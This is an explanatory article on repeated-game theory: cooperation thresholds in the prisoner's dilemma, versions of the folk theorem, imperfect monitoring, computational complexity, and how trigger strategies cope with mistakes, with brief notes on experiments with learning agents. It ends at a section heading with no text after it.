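# Reputation and folk-theorem cooperation in repeated games, and whether learning agents discover trigger strategies unprompted

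## Why can repetition make cooperation a selfish choice?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision many times and remember what happened before. Economists, political scientists and biologists use repeated games to explain why parties often keep their side of a bargain without affection for one another or a contract to bind them, as when rival firms keep their prices high or neighbours return favours. A player who cheats today may lose more tomorrow, when the other side responds. If that later loss outweighs today's gain, a player who cares only about its own payoff does best to cooperate.

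### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Ann and Ben, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can make a binding promise. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor separately tempts two suspects to confess against each other. Staying silent is the cooperative move. The payoffs below are the usual ones, with Ann's listed first.

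| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers studying the repeated version usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S (here, 3 against 2.5), so that the two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

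If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for her either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, Ann needs to know only her own payoffs to reach this conclusion. Ben faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

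Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

In early 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation tested whether real people would learn to reach such an equilibrium. They had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times, and the colleagues did not settle on constant defection. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, sent brief comments on a draft of their report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he already distinguished in those comments between games of fixed length and games with no fixed end, and identified an equilibrium of the open-ended game in which both players cooperate.

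### Plans for every history, and the weight of the future

The stage game is the single-round game that the players repeat. After each round, each player sees what the other did, and the history is the list of both players' moves so far. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ᵗ possible histories after t rounds.

A strategy in the repeated game is a plan that assigns an action to every possible history. Even a three-round match has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories at which a player might have to move, so there are 2²¹, or just over two million, different plans. A plan must cover even the histories that following it would never bring about, because Ann has to know what Ben would do after a defection when she decides whether to defect.

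To compare plans, a player has to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. A payoff one round away counts δ times its face value, a payoff two rounds away δ² times, and so on. A player who receives the same amount c in every round therefore values the whole stream at

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

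To derive the formula, let the sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equal z. Multiplying z by δ gives the same series without its leading 1, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ).

δ can measure patience, as when a firm prefers a euro this year to a euro next year, or the probability that there is another round. Under the second reading, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 5 rounds when δ = 0.8 and about 1.7 when δ = 0.4. The calculations are the same under both readings, and if players are impatient and the game might also end, δ is the discount factor for patience multiplied by the probability of another round. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, applied the probability reading to animals. They wrote it as w, the chance that the same two individuals meet again, which depends on factors such as how long they live and how far they roam. The same quantity might explain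 why customers tip better in their local restaurant than in a distant one.

### How patient must the players be?

Consider the plan that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate in the first round, go on cooperating as long as nobody has defected, and defect forever once anybody has. Suppose Ben follows it. If Ann follows it too, they cooperate in every round and she gets

R/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets T once. From the next round on Ben defects forever, and the best she can do against that is to defect as well, for P in each round:

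T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good for her when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work through the same example in *Discounted Repeated Games* and explain that a player has to care about tomorrow at least half as much as about today. When they raise only the temptation payoff, from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the formula because a player deciding whether to defect on a cooperator would never receive it.

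| δ | Value of cooperating throughout | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3/0.6 = 5.00 | 5 + 0.4/0.6 = 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 3/0.5 = 6.00 | 5 + 0.5/0.5 = 6.00 |
| 0.8 | 3/0.2 = 15.00 | 5 + 0.8/0.2 = 9.00 |

At δ = 0.4, Ann gains 2 points today by defecting, because she gets 5 instead of 3. She then loses 2 points in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3, but after discounting, those losses are worth only 0.8, 0.32, 0.128 and so on, about 1.33 in total, so she defects. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, there is a 60% chance that it ends before Ben can punish her. At δ = 0.8, the same losses add up to 8 points against the same gain of 2, so she cooperates purely out of self-interest.

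She gains nothing by waiting to defect. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, considers defection in any later round and finds that the condition on δ stays the same, because after any number of rounds of unbroken cooperation, the future looks the same as it did at the start. A harsher threat from Ben would not sustain cooperation at δ = 0.4. A player who always defects gets at least 1 in each round whatever the opponent does, so no punishment can be harsher than grim trigger's, and no plan in this game can support mutual cooperation in every round when δ is below 0.5.

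### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The argument so far assumes that Ben would carry out his punishment. But punishing Ann can lower Ben's own payoff too, and Ann has no reason to fear a threat that Ben would not want to carry out. A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can include such empty threats, because it requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays the same. If both players cooperate throughout, the punishments never happen, so this condition can hold even if Ben would be worse off carrying them out.

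The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, called subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires that no player can gain by deviating from their strategy after any history, including histories that the strategies never produce. In practice, it is enough to check that no player can gain, after any history, by deviating once and then returning to their strategy.

Slantchev shows the difference with a version of grim trigger in which a player punishes only the *other* side's defections. Suppose Ben has just defected by accident. Ann will now defect forever, but under his strategy, Ben still cooperates in the next round because Ann has not yet defected. He would get 0 in that round and 1 in each round afterwards, whereas defecting at once would get him 1 in every round. Ben will therefore not follow his strategy, so it fails Selten's test, even though two players using it are in Nash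 equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5.

Proper grim trigger fixes this fault by reacting to defections by either side, including the player's own. Once anyone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever. A player who cooperates anyway loses 1 point in that round and gains nothing later, so each prefers to defect and the threat is credible. If no one has defected, the inequality already derived applies, so grim trigger is subgame-perfect whenever δ ≥ 0.5. Jackson and colleagues conclude more generally that, to support good behaviour, a punishment must leave the offender worse off and must itself be an equilibrium.

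### What a known last round does

All of this depends on there always being a future. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect, whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in round 99, and since nothing they do then can change round 100, they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, shows that constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are. Slantchev proves that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game also produces defection in every round, so cooperation fails even without Selten's stricter requirement of subgame perfection.

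People do not play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that behaviour in long matches of fixed length differs little from behaviour in matches of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. This has led many philosophers and economists to examine the induction's assumptions closely. Ann has to keep believing that Ben is rational and will therefore defect next round, even after he has cooperated for, say, fifty rounds, which the induction rules out for a rational player. Long stretches of cooperation become possible in equilibrium if players ignore very small differences in total payoff, are simple machines that cannot count as far as the last round, or suspect that the opponent may not be a calculating egoist. But each of these relaxed assumptions also allows many uncooperative equilibria.

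Backward induction might seem to threaten the open-ended game too, because no real relationship lasts forever. A shopkeeper and a customer can be certain that they will never make more than a trillion transactions, and a ceiling that both know about is enough to start the induction. But a constant continuation probability δ allows no such ceiling. With δ = 0.8, the chance of getting through another 100 rounds is about two in ten billion, but it is never zero, and the future looks the same from every round. If the probability of continuing instead shrank on a schedule known to both players and stayed low, they could compute the round at which punishment stops deterring defection, and cooperation would unravel from there. The Encyclopedia objects that this requires the shopkeeper and the customer to work out the exact day, each confident that the other has done the same calculation. Still,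 a match announced as 100 rounds and a match that ends at random are different problems, and a player that reasons well may behave differently in the two.

### Permanent defection never goes away

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not make mutual defection less stable. Suppose Ben plans to defect after every history. Ann can't change what he does later, so she loses 1 point each time she cooperates and gains nothing in return. Her best reply is always to defect, and so is his best reply to that. This holds after every history and at every δ, even 0.999. More generally, Jackson and colleagues note that repeating an equilibrium of the stage game is always subgame-perfect.

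So at δ = 0.8, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium worth 15 to each player and another worth 5. The folk theorem shows that it has many more. Above the threshold of 0.5, cooperation can sustain itself once both players expect it. For players who learn by experience, it is harder to explain how they would come to expect it.

### From equilibrium to learning

A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that have led to more reward. It doesn't need a description of the game, and it may play many thousands of rounds before its behaviour settles.

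A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. In a game experiment, the researcher describes the rules in words, lists the rounds so far and asks the model for a move. The model's training text almost certainly included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so it starts very differently from a reinforcement learner that begins with no knowledge.

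Neither kind of agent starts out in an equilibrium, and the cooperative one is hard to reach because defecting earns the highest payoff against both a partner who always defects and one who always cooperates. Cooperating is the better choice only against a partner who already cooperates conditionally. There may be no such partner at the start of learning, so a cooperative equilibrium can exist without any learner finding it.

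Learners can also arrive at a trigger strategy when the theory predicts defection. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) applied the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) to Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In one simulation, the payoffs put the threshold at 0.4 and the discount factor was only 0.2, so the analysis predicted permanent defection, but the learner ended at grim trigger. The paper explains that some situations came up too rarely for the estimates to reach their true values. This single run therefore looks more like unfinished learning than a refutation of the threshold.

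*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports cooperation among Q-learners that had no memory of past play and so could not punish defection. They played a family of prisoner's dilemmas, with 1,000 simulations for each setting, and settled on defection only where joint cooperation was not very attractive. Elsewhere they cooperated much of the time, in irregular cycles. When both defected, the estimated value of defection soon fell and they drifted back to cooperation. Researchers are still working out why such cooperation arises, and *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) reviews several studies that trace it to random fluctuations in the learning process.

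A high rate of cooperation between two learning agents is thus weak evidence that either has learned a trigger strategy. The agents may have learned to punish defection, or their learning rule may have led them to cooperate without learning to punish, in which case they might not respond to a partner that began to defect.

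## What does the folk theorem say, and why is it true?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria besides constant cooperation and constant defection. Threats can also sustain an arrangement in which the players take turns, or one in which Ann regularly exploits Ben. The folk theorem describes the whole range of average payoffs that threats can support when the players are patient enough. Its versions differ in how credible the punishments must be and how well the players can see what the others did. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it, as Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) point out in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*.

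### Feasible payoffs and the minmax floor

Game theorists usually state the theorem in average payoffs per round, which they get by multiplying a player's discounted total by 1 − δ. A player who gets 3 in every round has a total of 3/(1 − δ) and an average of 3, so payoffs in the repeated game can be compared directly with payoffs in the stage game.

A combination of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs from the stage game's outcomes. On a graph with Ann's payoff on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are the points (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). The feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure with these corners, and the players can get close to any point inside it by cycling through the outcomes in the right proportions.

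In some games, players can cycle between outcomes to get average payoffs that a single round cannot give them. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, gives the example of a couple who prefer different evenings out but would rather go together than apart. If they take turns choosing, they are always together, but if each tosses a private coin to decide, they will sometimes end up apart. A coin toss that both can see would also keep them together.

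The theorem also needs a floor. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In symbols, player i's minmax payoff is

mᵢ = min over the others' actions of (max over i's own actions of uᵢ),

where uᵢ is i's payoff in the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's minmax payoff is 1, because Ben can do nothing worse to her than defect.

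The others may randomise, and in some games this lowers the floor. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the second player had to choose heads or tails without randomising, the first could anticipate the choice and win 1 every time. By tossing the coin, the second player holds the first to an average of 0.

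Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least its minmax payoff. No Nash equilibrium can give a player less, because the player could instead play the best reply to the others' actions in each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out every point where either player gets less than 1. The remaining region has corners at (1, 1), (4.33, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4.33) and covers two thirds of the feasible area. Near the corner at (4.33, 1), Ann defects on a cooperating Ben in about two rounds out of three, and Ben does barely better than he would if both always defected.

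### The Nash version

In the simplest version, a Nash equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minmax payoff, provided that δ is close enough to 1.

To prove it, choose a sequence of actions that produces the desired averages, and let everyone follow it. If one player departs from the sequence, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. Write v for a player's average payoff from the sequence, m for its minmax payoff and M for the highest payoff it can get in any single round. Following the sequence is worth v. Departing is worth at most M for one round and m in every later round, an average of (1 − δ)M + δm. The player therefore has no reason to depart if v ≥ (1 − δ)M + δm, or

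δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − m).

Since v is greater than m, the right-hand side is below 1, so some δ below 1 satisfies the condition. For mutual cooperation, where M = 5, v = 3 and m = 1, the formula gives grim trigger's threshold of 0.5. If the sequence is a cycle, the average payoff from a given period onward depends on where the players are in the cycle, but the differences vanish as δ approaches 1.

This proof doesn't show that players would want to carry out the punishment. Suppose that Ann and Ben gain a third move, sabotage. A player who sabotages gets −2 whatever the other does, and a player who faces sabotage gets 0 unless it sabotages too. In a single round, sabotage always gives a player less than either other move would, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the stage game. But each player can now hold the other to 0, and with m = 0 the formula gives a threshold of 0.4 for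 mutual cooperation. Ben's threat to sabotage Ann forever is not credible, because he would get −2 in every round he carried it out and could get at least 0 by stopping.

The difficulty disappears if players care only about their long-run average payoff and do not discount, because a punishment of any fixed length then doesn't lower the punisher's average. For that case, *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) notes that subgame-perfect equilibrium requires no stricter conditions on payoffs than Nash equilibrium. With discounting, punishers need an incentive to carry out the punishment.

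### Friedman's version: return to a stage-game equilibrium

In the economist James Friedman's (1971) version, players punish a deviation by switching permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. They need no further incentive to carry out the punishment, because no player can gain by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium. Any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than this equilibrium can therefore be sustained in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game if δ is high enough.

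The players follow the agreed sequence until someone departs from it and then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. This threat is credible because repeating a stage-game equilibrium is always subgame-perfect. Before any departure, the inequality from the Nash version applies with e in place of m.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game and gives both players their minmax payoffs. As Manea observes, Friedman's theorem therefore already covers every feasible pair of payoffs above the minmax payoffs. In the game with sabotage, it covers only payoffs above 1, although the minmax payoff is 0.

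### An unfair equilibrium

The payoffs need not be equal. Suppose Ann and Ben repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds, and then Ann defects while Ben cooperates. Ann gets 3, 3 and 5, and Ben gets 3, 3 and 0. As δ approaches 1, Ann's average payoff approaches 11/3 (about 3.67) and Ben's approaches 2. If either player departs from the cycle, both defect forever.

Ben has the stronger reason to depart, and he is most tempted in the second round, just before Ann exploits him. To find how patient he must be, subtract from every payoff the 1 point per round that he would get under punishment. If he continues, he gets 2 now, −1 in the next round and 2 in the round after that, and then the same three numbers repeat. This stream is worth

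(2 − δ + 2δ²)/(1 − δ³).

If he defects now, he gets 5, which is 4 more than the punishment payoff, and nothing extra afterwards. He continues if

2 − δ + 2δ² ≥ 4(1 − δ³),

or 4δ³ + 2δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0. This holds when δ is at least about 0.743. The same calculation for the other rounds gives these minimum values:

| Round of the cycle | Ann's minimum δ | Ben's minimum δ |
|---|---|---|
| First mutual cooperation | 0.44 | 0.65 |
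| Second mutual cooperation | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Ann defects on Ben | none | 0.37 |

Ben would gain only 1 point by defecting in the round in which Ann exploits him, and two rounds of mutual cooperation follow. One round earlier, he could gain 2 points by defecting, and Ann is due to exploit him in the next round.

At δ = 0.7, the players can sustain constant mutual cooperation but not this cycle. At δ = 0.8, they can sustain either. In the cycle, Ben accepts regular exploitation because two rounds of cooperation in every three are worth more to him than permanent defection.

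### Fudenberg and Maskin: reward the punishers

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) made harsher punishments credible by rewarding the players who carry them out. They proved that if the set of feasible payoffs has full dimension, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any feasible combination that gives each player strictly more than its minmax payoff, provided δ is high enough. Full dimension means that the feasible payoffs fill an area rather than lie along a line when there are two players, and fill a volume when there are three.

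Manea's outline of the proof has three phases:

1. The players follow the agreed sequence. If one of them departs, phase 2 begins against that player.
2. The others hold the offender to its minmax payoff for T rounds. If one of them fails to do its part, phase 2 starts again with that player as the target.
3. The players then settle permanently on payoffs that leave the offender worse off than the original sequence did, though still above its minmax payoff. Everyone else gets a small bonus on top of what they would have got as the offender. Any departure starts phase 2 against whoever departed.

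The punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from an offence. If v′ is the offender's payoff in phase 3, T has to satisfy

(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)(v′ − m) > M − v′.

In the game with sabotage, if δ = 0.9 and v′ = 2, one round of punishment gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on the left, which is less than the 5 − 2 = 3 on the right. Two rounds give 3.42, which is enough.

Now suppose that Ann has defected and Ben has to sabotage her for two rounds while she goes on defecting. Without a bonus, he would get −2 in each of those rounds and 2 in every round after that. If he refused and defected, he would get 1 immediately, 0 in each of the two rounds in which Ann punished him, and 2 in every round after that. Refusing is better for him at every δ. A bonus of 0.5 raises his payoff in every round after he finishes punishing her to 2.5. With this bonus, punishing beats refusing by a discounted total of 0.87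 points at δ = 0.9.

The dimensionality condition is there to make the bonus possible. If Ann and Ben always received identical payoffs, nobody could reward Ben for punishing Ann without rewarding Ann too. Manea reports that Dilip Abreu, Prajit Dutta and Lones Smith (1994) weakened the condition to require only that no two players rank the possible outcomes, and lotteries over them, in the same way. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin also proved a version without this kind of condition, in which the players hold down each other's payoffs at the same time.

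Punishment is also harder to sustain if the punishers have to randomise, as in matching pennies. A punisher may earn more from one action than from another, and it would then choose that action every time. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to make the later bonus depend on what the punisher earned while punishing, so that all the actions it should mix leave it equally well off overall.

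### Abreu's penal codes

The folk theorem shows that a high enough δ can support a given set of payoffs. Abreu (1988) instead took δ as given and asked what the players can sustain. His answer was to threaten every offender with the worst credible punishment. This punishment, called the player's optimal penal code, is the subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives that player the lowest payoff.

Abreu proved that if any subgame-perfect equilibrium supports a course of play, optimal penal codes support it too. In the original equilibrium, an offender expects some equilibrium to follow its offence. Replacing that equilibrium with the worst one for the offender cannot make the offence more attractive, and the threat remains credible because the replacement is itself an equilibrium. The players therefore need only one agreed path and one punishment path for each player. An offence during a punishment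 starts the new offender's punishment path. Each player's punishment can be the same for small and large offences, because it deters both.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is an optimal penal code because it holds the offender to the minmax payoff. When players can also sabotage, a much shorter punishment works better. After either player departs from cooperation, both sabotage for one round and then cooperate again. If either refuses to sabotage, they repeat the sabotage round.

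A player that defects on a cooperator gains 2 points today but loses 5 tomorrow, when it gets −2 instead of 3. A player that refuses to sabotage also gains 2 points today, getting 0 instead of −2, and loses 5 tomorrow. Neither deviation raises the player's total payoff if 2 ≤ 5δ, so this plan supports cooperation when δ is at least 0.4, whereas the threat of permanent mutual defection requires at least 0.5. At δ = 0.4, the discounted average payoff of a player about to enter the punishment is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0. This is its minmax payoff, so no harsher threat is possible.

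Theorists call this pattern stick and carrot. In Abreu's (1986) analysis of cartels, firms can respond to cheating with one period of very high output and then go back to restricting output. The prospect of returning to cooperation makes the players willing to carry out the punishment, so a quick return doesn't mean the threat is weak.

### When players cannot see who cheated

All these proofs assume that everyone sees every action. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied a cartel in which each firm secretly chooses how much to produce. The firms see the market price, but it depends on both their total output and demand, which none of them can observe. A low price might mean that a firm overproduced or only that demand fell.

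In the equilibria that Green and Porter examined, the firms restrict output until the price falls below a set level. They then produce the larger quantities of the stage-game equilibrium for T periods before restricting output again. No firm overproduces before a price war, so every price war starts because demand was weak, and all the firms know this. They still have to carry it out, because if they didn't respond to low prices, any firm could overproduce and blame demand.

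Manea's formula for the firms' profits shows the cost. Let u be the profit per period from restricting output, measured relative to the profit during a price war, and let λ be the probability that the price stays above the trigger level when nobody cheats. The average profit is

v = (1 − δ)u / (1 − δλ − δᵀ⁺¹(1 − λ)).

With δ = 0.9, five-period price wars, and a 0.05 probability that weak demand sets one off, v is about 0.84u. The firms lose about 16% of their gains from collusion to price wars, even though no firm cheats.

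More patience does not necessarily reduce such losses. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, analyses a partnership structured as a prisoner's dilemma. Each partner gets 2 if both make an effort and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the other gets −1. The partners see whether their joint result is good or bad, but not each other's effort. A good result has probability p if both make an effort and a lower probability q if one shirks.

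Suppose that p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. If the partners shirk forever after the first bad result, their average payoff is about 1.05 at δ = 0.9 but only 0.18 at δ = 0.99. A bad result is sure to come eventually, and the permanent punishment that follows lowers their average payoff more when they put more weight on the distant future.

They can do better by letting a public lottery decide whether to forgive each bad result. At δ = 0.9, they can forgive 84% of bad results and still deter shirking, and at δ = 0.99 almost 99%. But the rarer punishment costs more when it comes, and the two effects cancel exactly. The best average payoff that the partners can reach while treating each other identically is

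2 − (1 − p)/(p − q),

which is 1.75 here and does not depend on δ. They can get close to 2 only if the result tells them more about their effort.

The loss arises because a bad result is equally strong evidence against both partners, so they can punish it only by hurting both. If each partner's work had a separate result, the partner with a bad result could compensate the other. In Wolitzky's example, a payment of 1/(p − q), or 2.5 here, is enough. Shirking saves 1 point of effort but raises the chance of paying by 0.4, which adds 1 point to the expected payment. Since the payments cancel out over time, sufficiently patient partners get the full average of 2 each, and future favours can replace money.

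Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin (1994) turned this idea into a general theorem. The players must be able to use the public signal to detect each player's departures statistically and to tell one player's departures from another's. The second requirement, called pairwise full rank, means that for two players with a and b actions, changing their actions one player at a time produces a + b − 1 linearly independent probability distributions over the signal. Two partners with two actions each need three distributions, so a signal with only two values, good and bad, cannot satisfy the condition. If the signal meets these requirements and the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs has full dimension, sufficiently patient players can approximate any of those payoffs in equilibrium despite the noise.

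The theory becomes harder when players see different signals, as when each firm sees only its own sales. The players then have no shared record for coordinating punishments, so one firm may believe that a price war is due while another does not.

### Many equilibria, and no way to choose

The folk theorem identifies the payoffs that patient players can sustain but does not predict which of these payoffs they will get. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls this a weak point of the theorem. Wolitzky notes that economists sometimes assume that players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium if there is one.

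That assumption leaves out a difficulty. Suppose δ = 0.8, Ann follows the unfair cycle and Ben follows grim trigger. Each strategy belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a good deal of cooperation. In the third round, Ann defects as her plan requires. Ben takes this as an offence and defects from the fourth round on, which Ann in turn takes as an offence. They then defect forever, although both are patient, willing to cooperate and carry out their strategies without mistakes.

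The proofs avoid this problem because, in equilibrium, each player's strategy is already a best reply to the others' strategies. They don't explain how the players learned what to expect from one another. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) nevertheless draws the lesson that a learning agent's available strategies, and above all its memory, determine the outcome at least as much as its learning rule does. Memory matters for equilibrium because punishment depends on it, but the memoryless Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* still cooperated much of the time. The folk theorem limits what agents can sustain once each is making a best reply, and agents that are still learning, or that stopped before reaching a best reply, can reach other outcomes.

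### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Computing one of these many equilibria is easy in a two-player game. Michael Littman and Peter Stone (2005) gave an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the game. It works because keeping a single opponent's payoff as low as possible amounts to a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and computers solve such games quickly.

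Borgs and colleagues showed that with three players, even working out a player's minmax payoff can be intractable. They built a game in which two punishers can hold the third player to the lowest payoff only if the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is a standard example of a hard problem.

An equilibrium does not have to use minmax punishments, so this alone would not settle the question. Their main proof adds an extra player, called a kibitzer, to an arbitrary one-shot game. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the original players and names an alternative action. It then receives from that player whatever the player would have gained by switching, or gives the player the difference if switching would have been worse. The other players get 0.

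Each original player can avoid an expected loss by making its best reply in the original game, and the kibitzer can do so by copying a player's own choice. Since all payoffs add up to 0, everyone must average exactly 0 in equilibrium. The original players must therefore play a one-shot equilibrium in every round, because otherwise the kibitzer could profit by naming a better action for one of them.

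A fast method for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would thus also find equilibria of two-player one-shot games. Finding the latter is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, and even when all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1. Borgs and colleagues concluded that, unless fast methods exist for the whole class, no efficient learning rule can be a best reply to itself in every game with three or more players. If the others all used an efficient rule, a player could sometimes do better by using something else.

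Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept Borgs and colleagues' proof but dispute the conclusion. Borgs and colleagues limit the running time of the equilibrium strategies but require them to withstand any deviation, even one that no computer could work out in a reasonable time. They also give the players no private memory. Halpern and colleagues consider only deviations computable in polynomial time and let the players remember their own earlier computations. With these changes, and the standard assumption that secure public-key encryption exists, they can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

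Their equilibrium starts, like the folk theorem's, with a fixed sequence of actions. If one player departs from it, the others use their next moves to exchange encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use this number to generate coordinated moves that look random to the offender, which keeps the offender's payoff lower than they could by randomising separately. The offender sees every move but cannot break the encryption in time to predict the next one. In the basic version the punishment lasts forever, which makes it an empty threat. For a subgame-perfect version, Halpern and colleagues shorten the punishment and change the encryption keys regularly, so that nobody can gain much from a lucky guess at a key.

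The reply shows that computationally efficient strategies can be approximate best responses to one another if every player has limited computing power. But the algorithm starts from the full table of payoffs and assigns each player a strategy, including how to exchange encrypted messages. Players who learn separately from their own rewards would have to find such strategies themselves. In a two-player game such as the prisoner's dilemma, they need no encryption and an equilibrium is easy to compute, but both players still have to settle on the same one.

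## Which trigger strategies survive mistakes, and which do people choose?

So far, Ann and Ben have nearly always done what they meant to do, but real players make mistakes. A payment goes to the wrong account or a letter gets lost, and the other player sees a defection that nobody intended. Some trigger strategies return to cooperation within a round or two, and others never do.

### Six strategies and one mistake

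Many of the best-known strategies are memory-one, meaning they depend only on what both players did in the last round. The last round has four possible outcomes, so each strategy fits on one line of a table. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and all six strategies start with C.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
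| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C with probability q, otherwise D | C | C with probability q, otherwise D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | D | C | C |
| Two-round punishment | C | D | D | D, or C once two rounds have passed |

Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with a fixed chance q of overlooking a defection. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move after a win (a payoff of 5 or 3) and switches after a loss (1 or 0). A Forgiver player punishes once and then cooperates again whatever the partner does. In two-round punishment, a defection by either player starts the punishment, and cooperation resumes two rounds later even if somebody cooperated in between. This strategy doesn't quite fit the table, because the player has to remember how much of the punishment is over.

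Suppose Ann and Ben use the same strategy and have been cooperating, and then Ann defects by accident. The next table shows their moves from there, with Ann's listed first.

| Strategy | Mistake | 1 round later | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Generous tit-for-tat | DC | CD or CC | DC or CC | CD or CC | DC or CC |
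| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |
| Forgiver | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Two-round punishment | DC | DD | DD | CC | CC |

One mistake ends cooperation permanently under grim trigger, but under win-stay, lose-shift it causes only a single round of mutual defection. Ann's accidental defection earned her 5, so she defects again while Ben switches to defection. After that round, both return to cooperation.

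After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each punishing the other's previous defection. They average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. If the match is long enough for many accidents, the four outcomes become equally common and the average falls to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. This holds however rare the accidents are.

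Generosity breaks the cycle. If q is 1/4, the feud lasts three rounds on average before somebody lets a defection pass. But a player who forgives too readily invites exploitation. Ann can defect once, for a gain of T − R, and then go back to cooperating. Ben retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs her R − S in the next round. She has no reason to try it if

δ(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R,

or 3δ(1 − q) ≥ 2 with the usual payoffs. With q = 1/4, δ has to be at least 0.89, and with q = 1/3 no δ below 1 is high enough.

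Forgiver does no better than tit-for-tat here. It helps players out of mutual defection, but after a single slip Ann and Ben never defect in the same round. If they took turns instead of moving simultaneously, Ben would retaliate before Ann's next move. Ann would then see that both had defected, so she would cooperate, and Ben would too.

### Why tit-for-tat is rarely subgame-perfect

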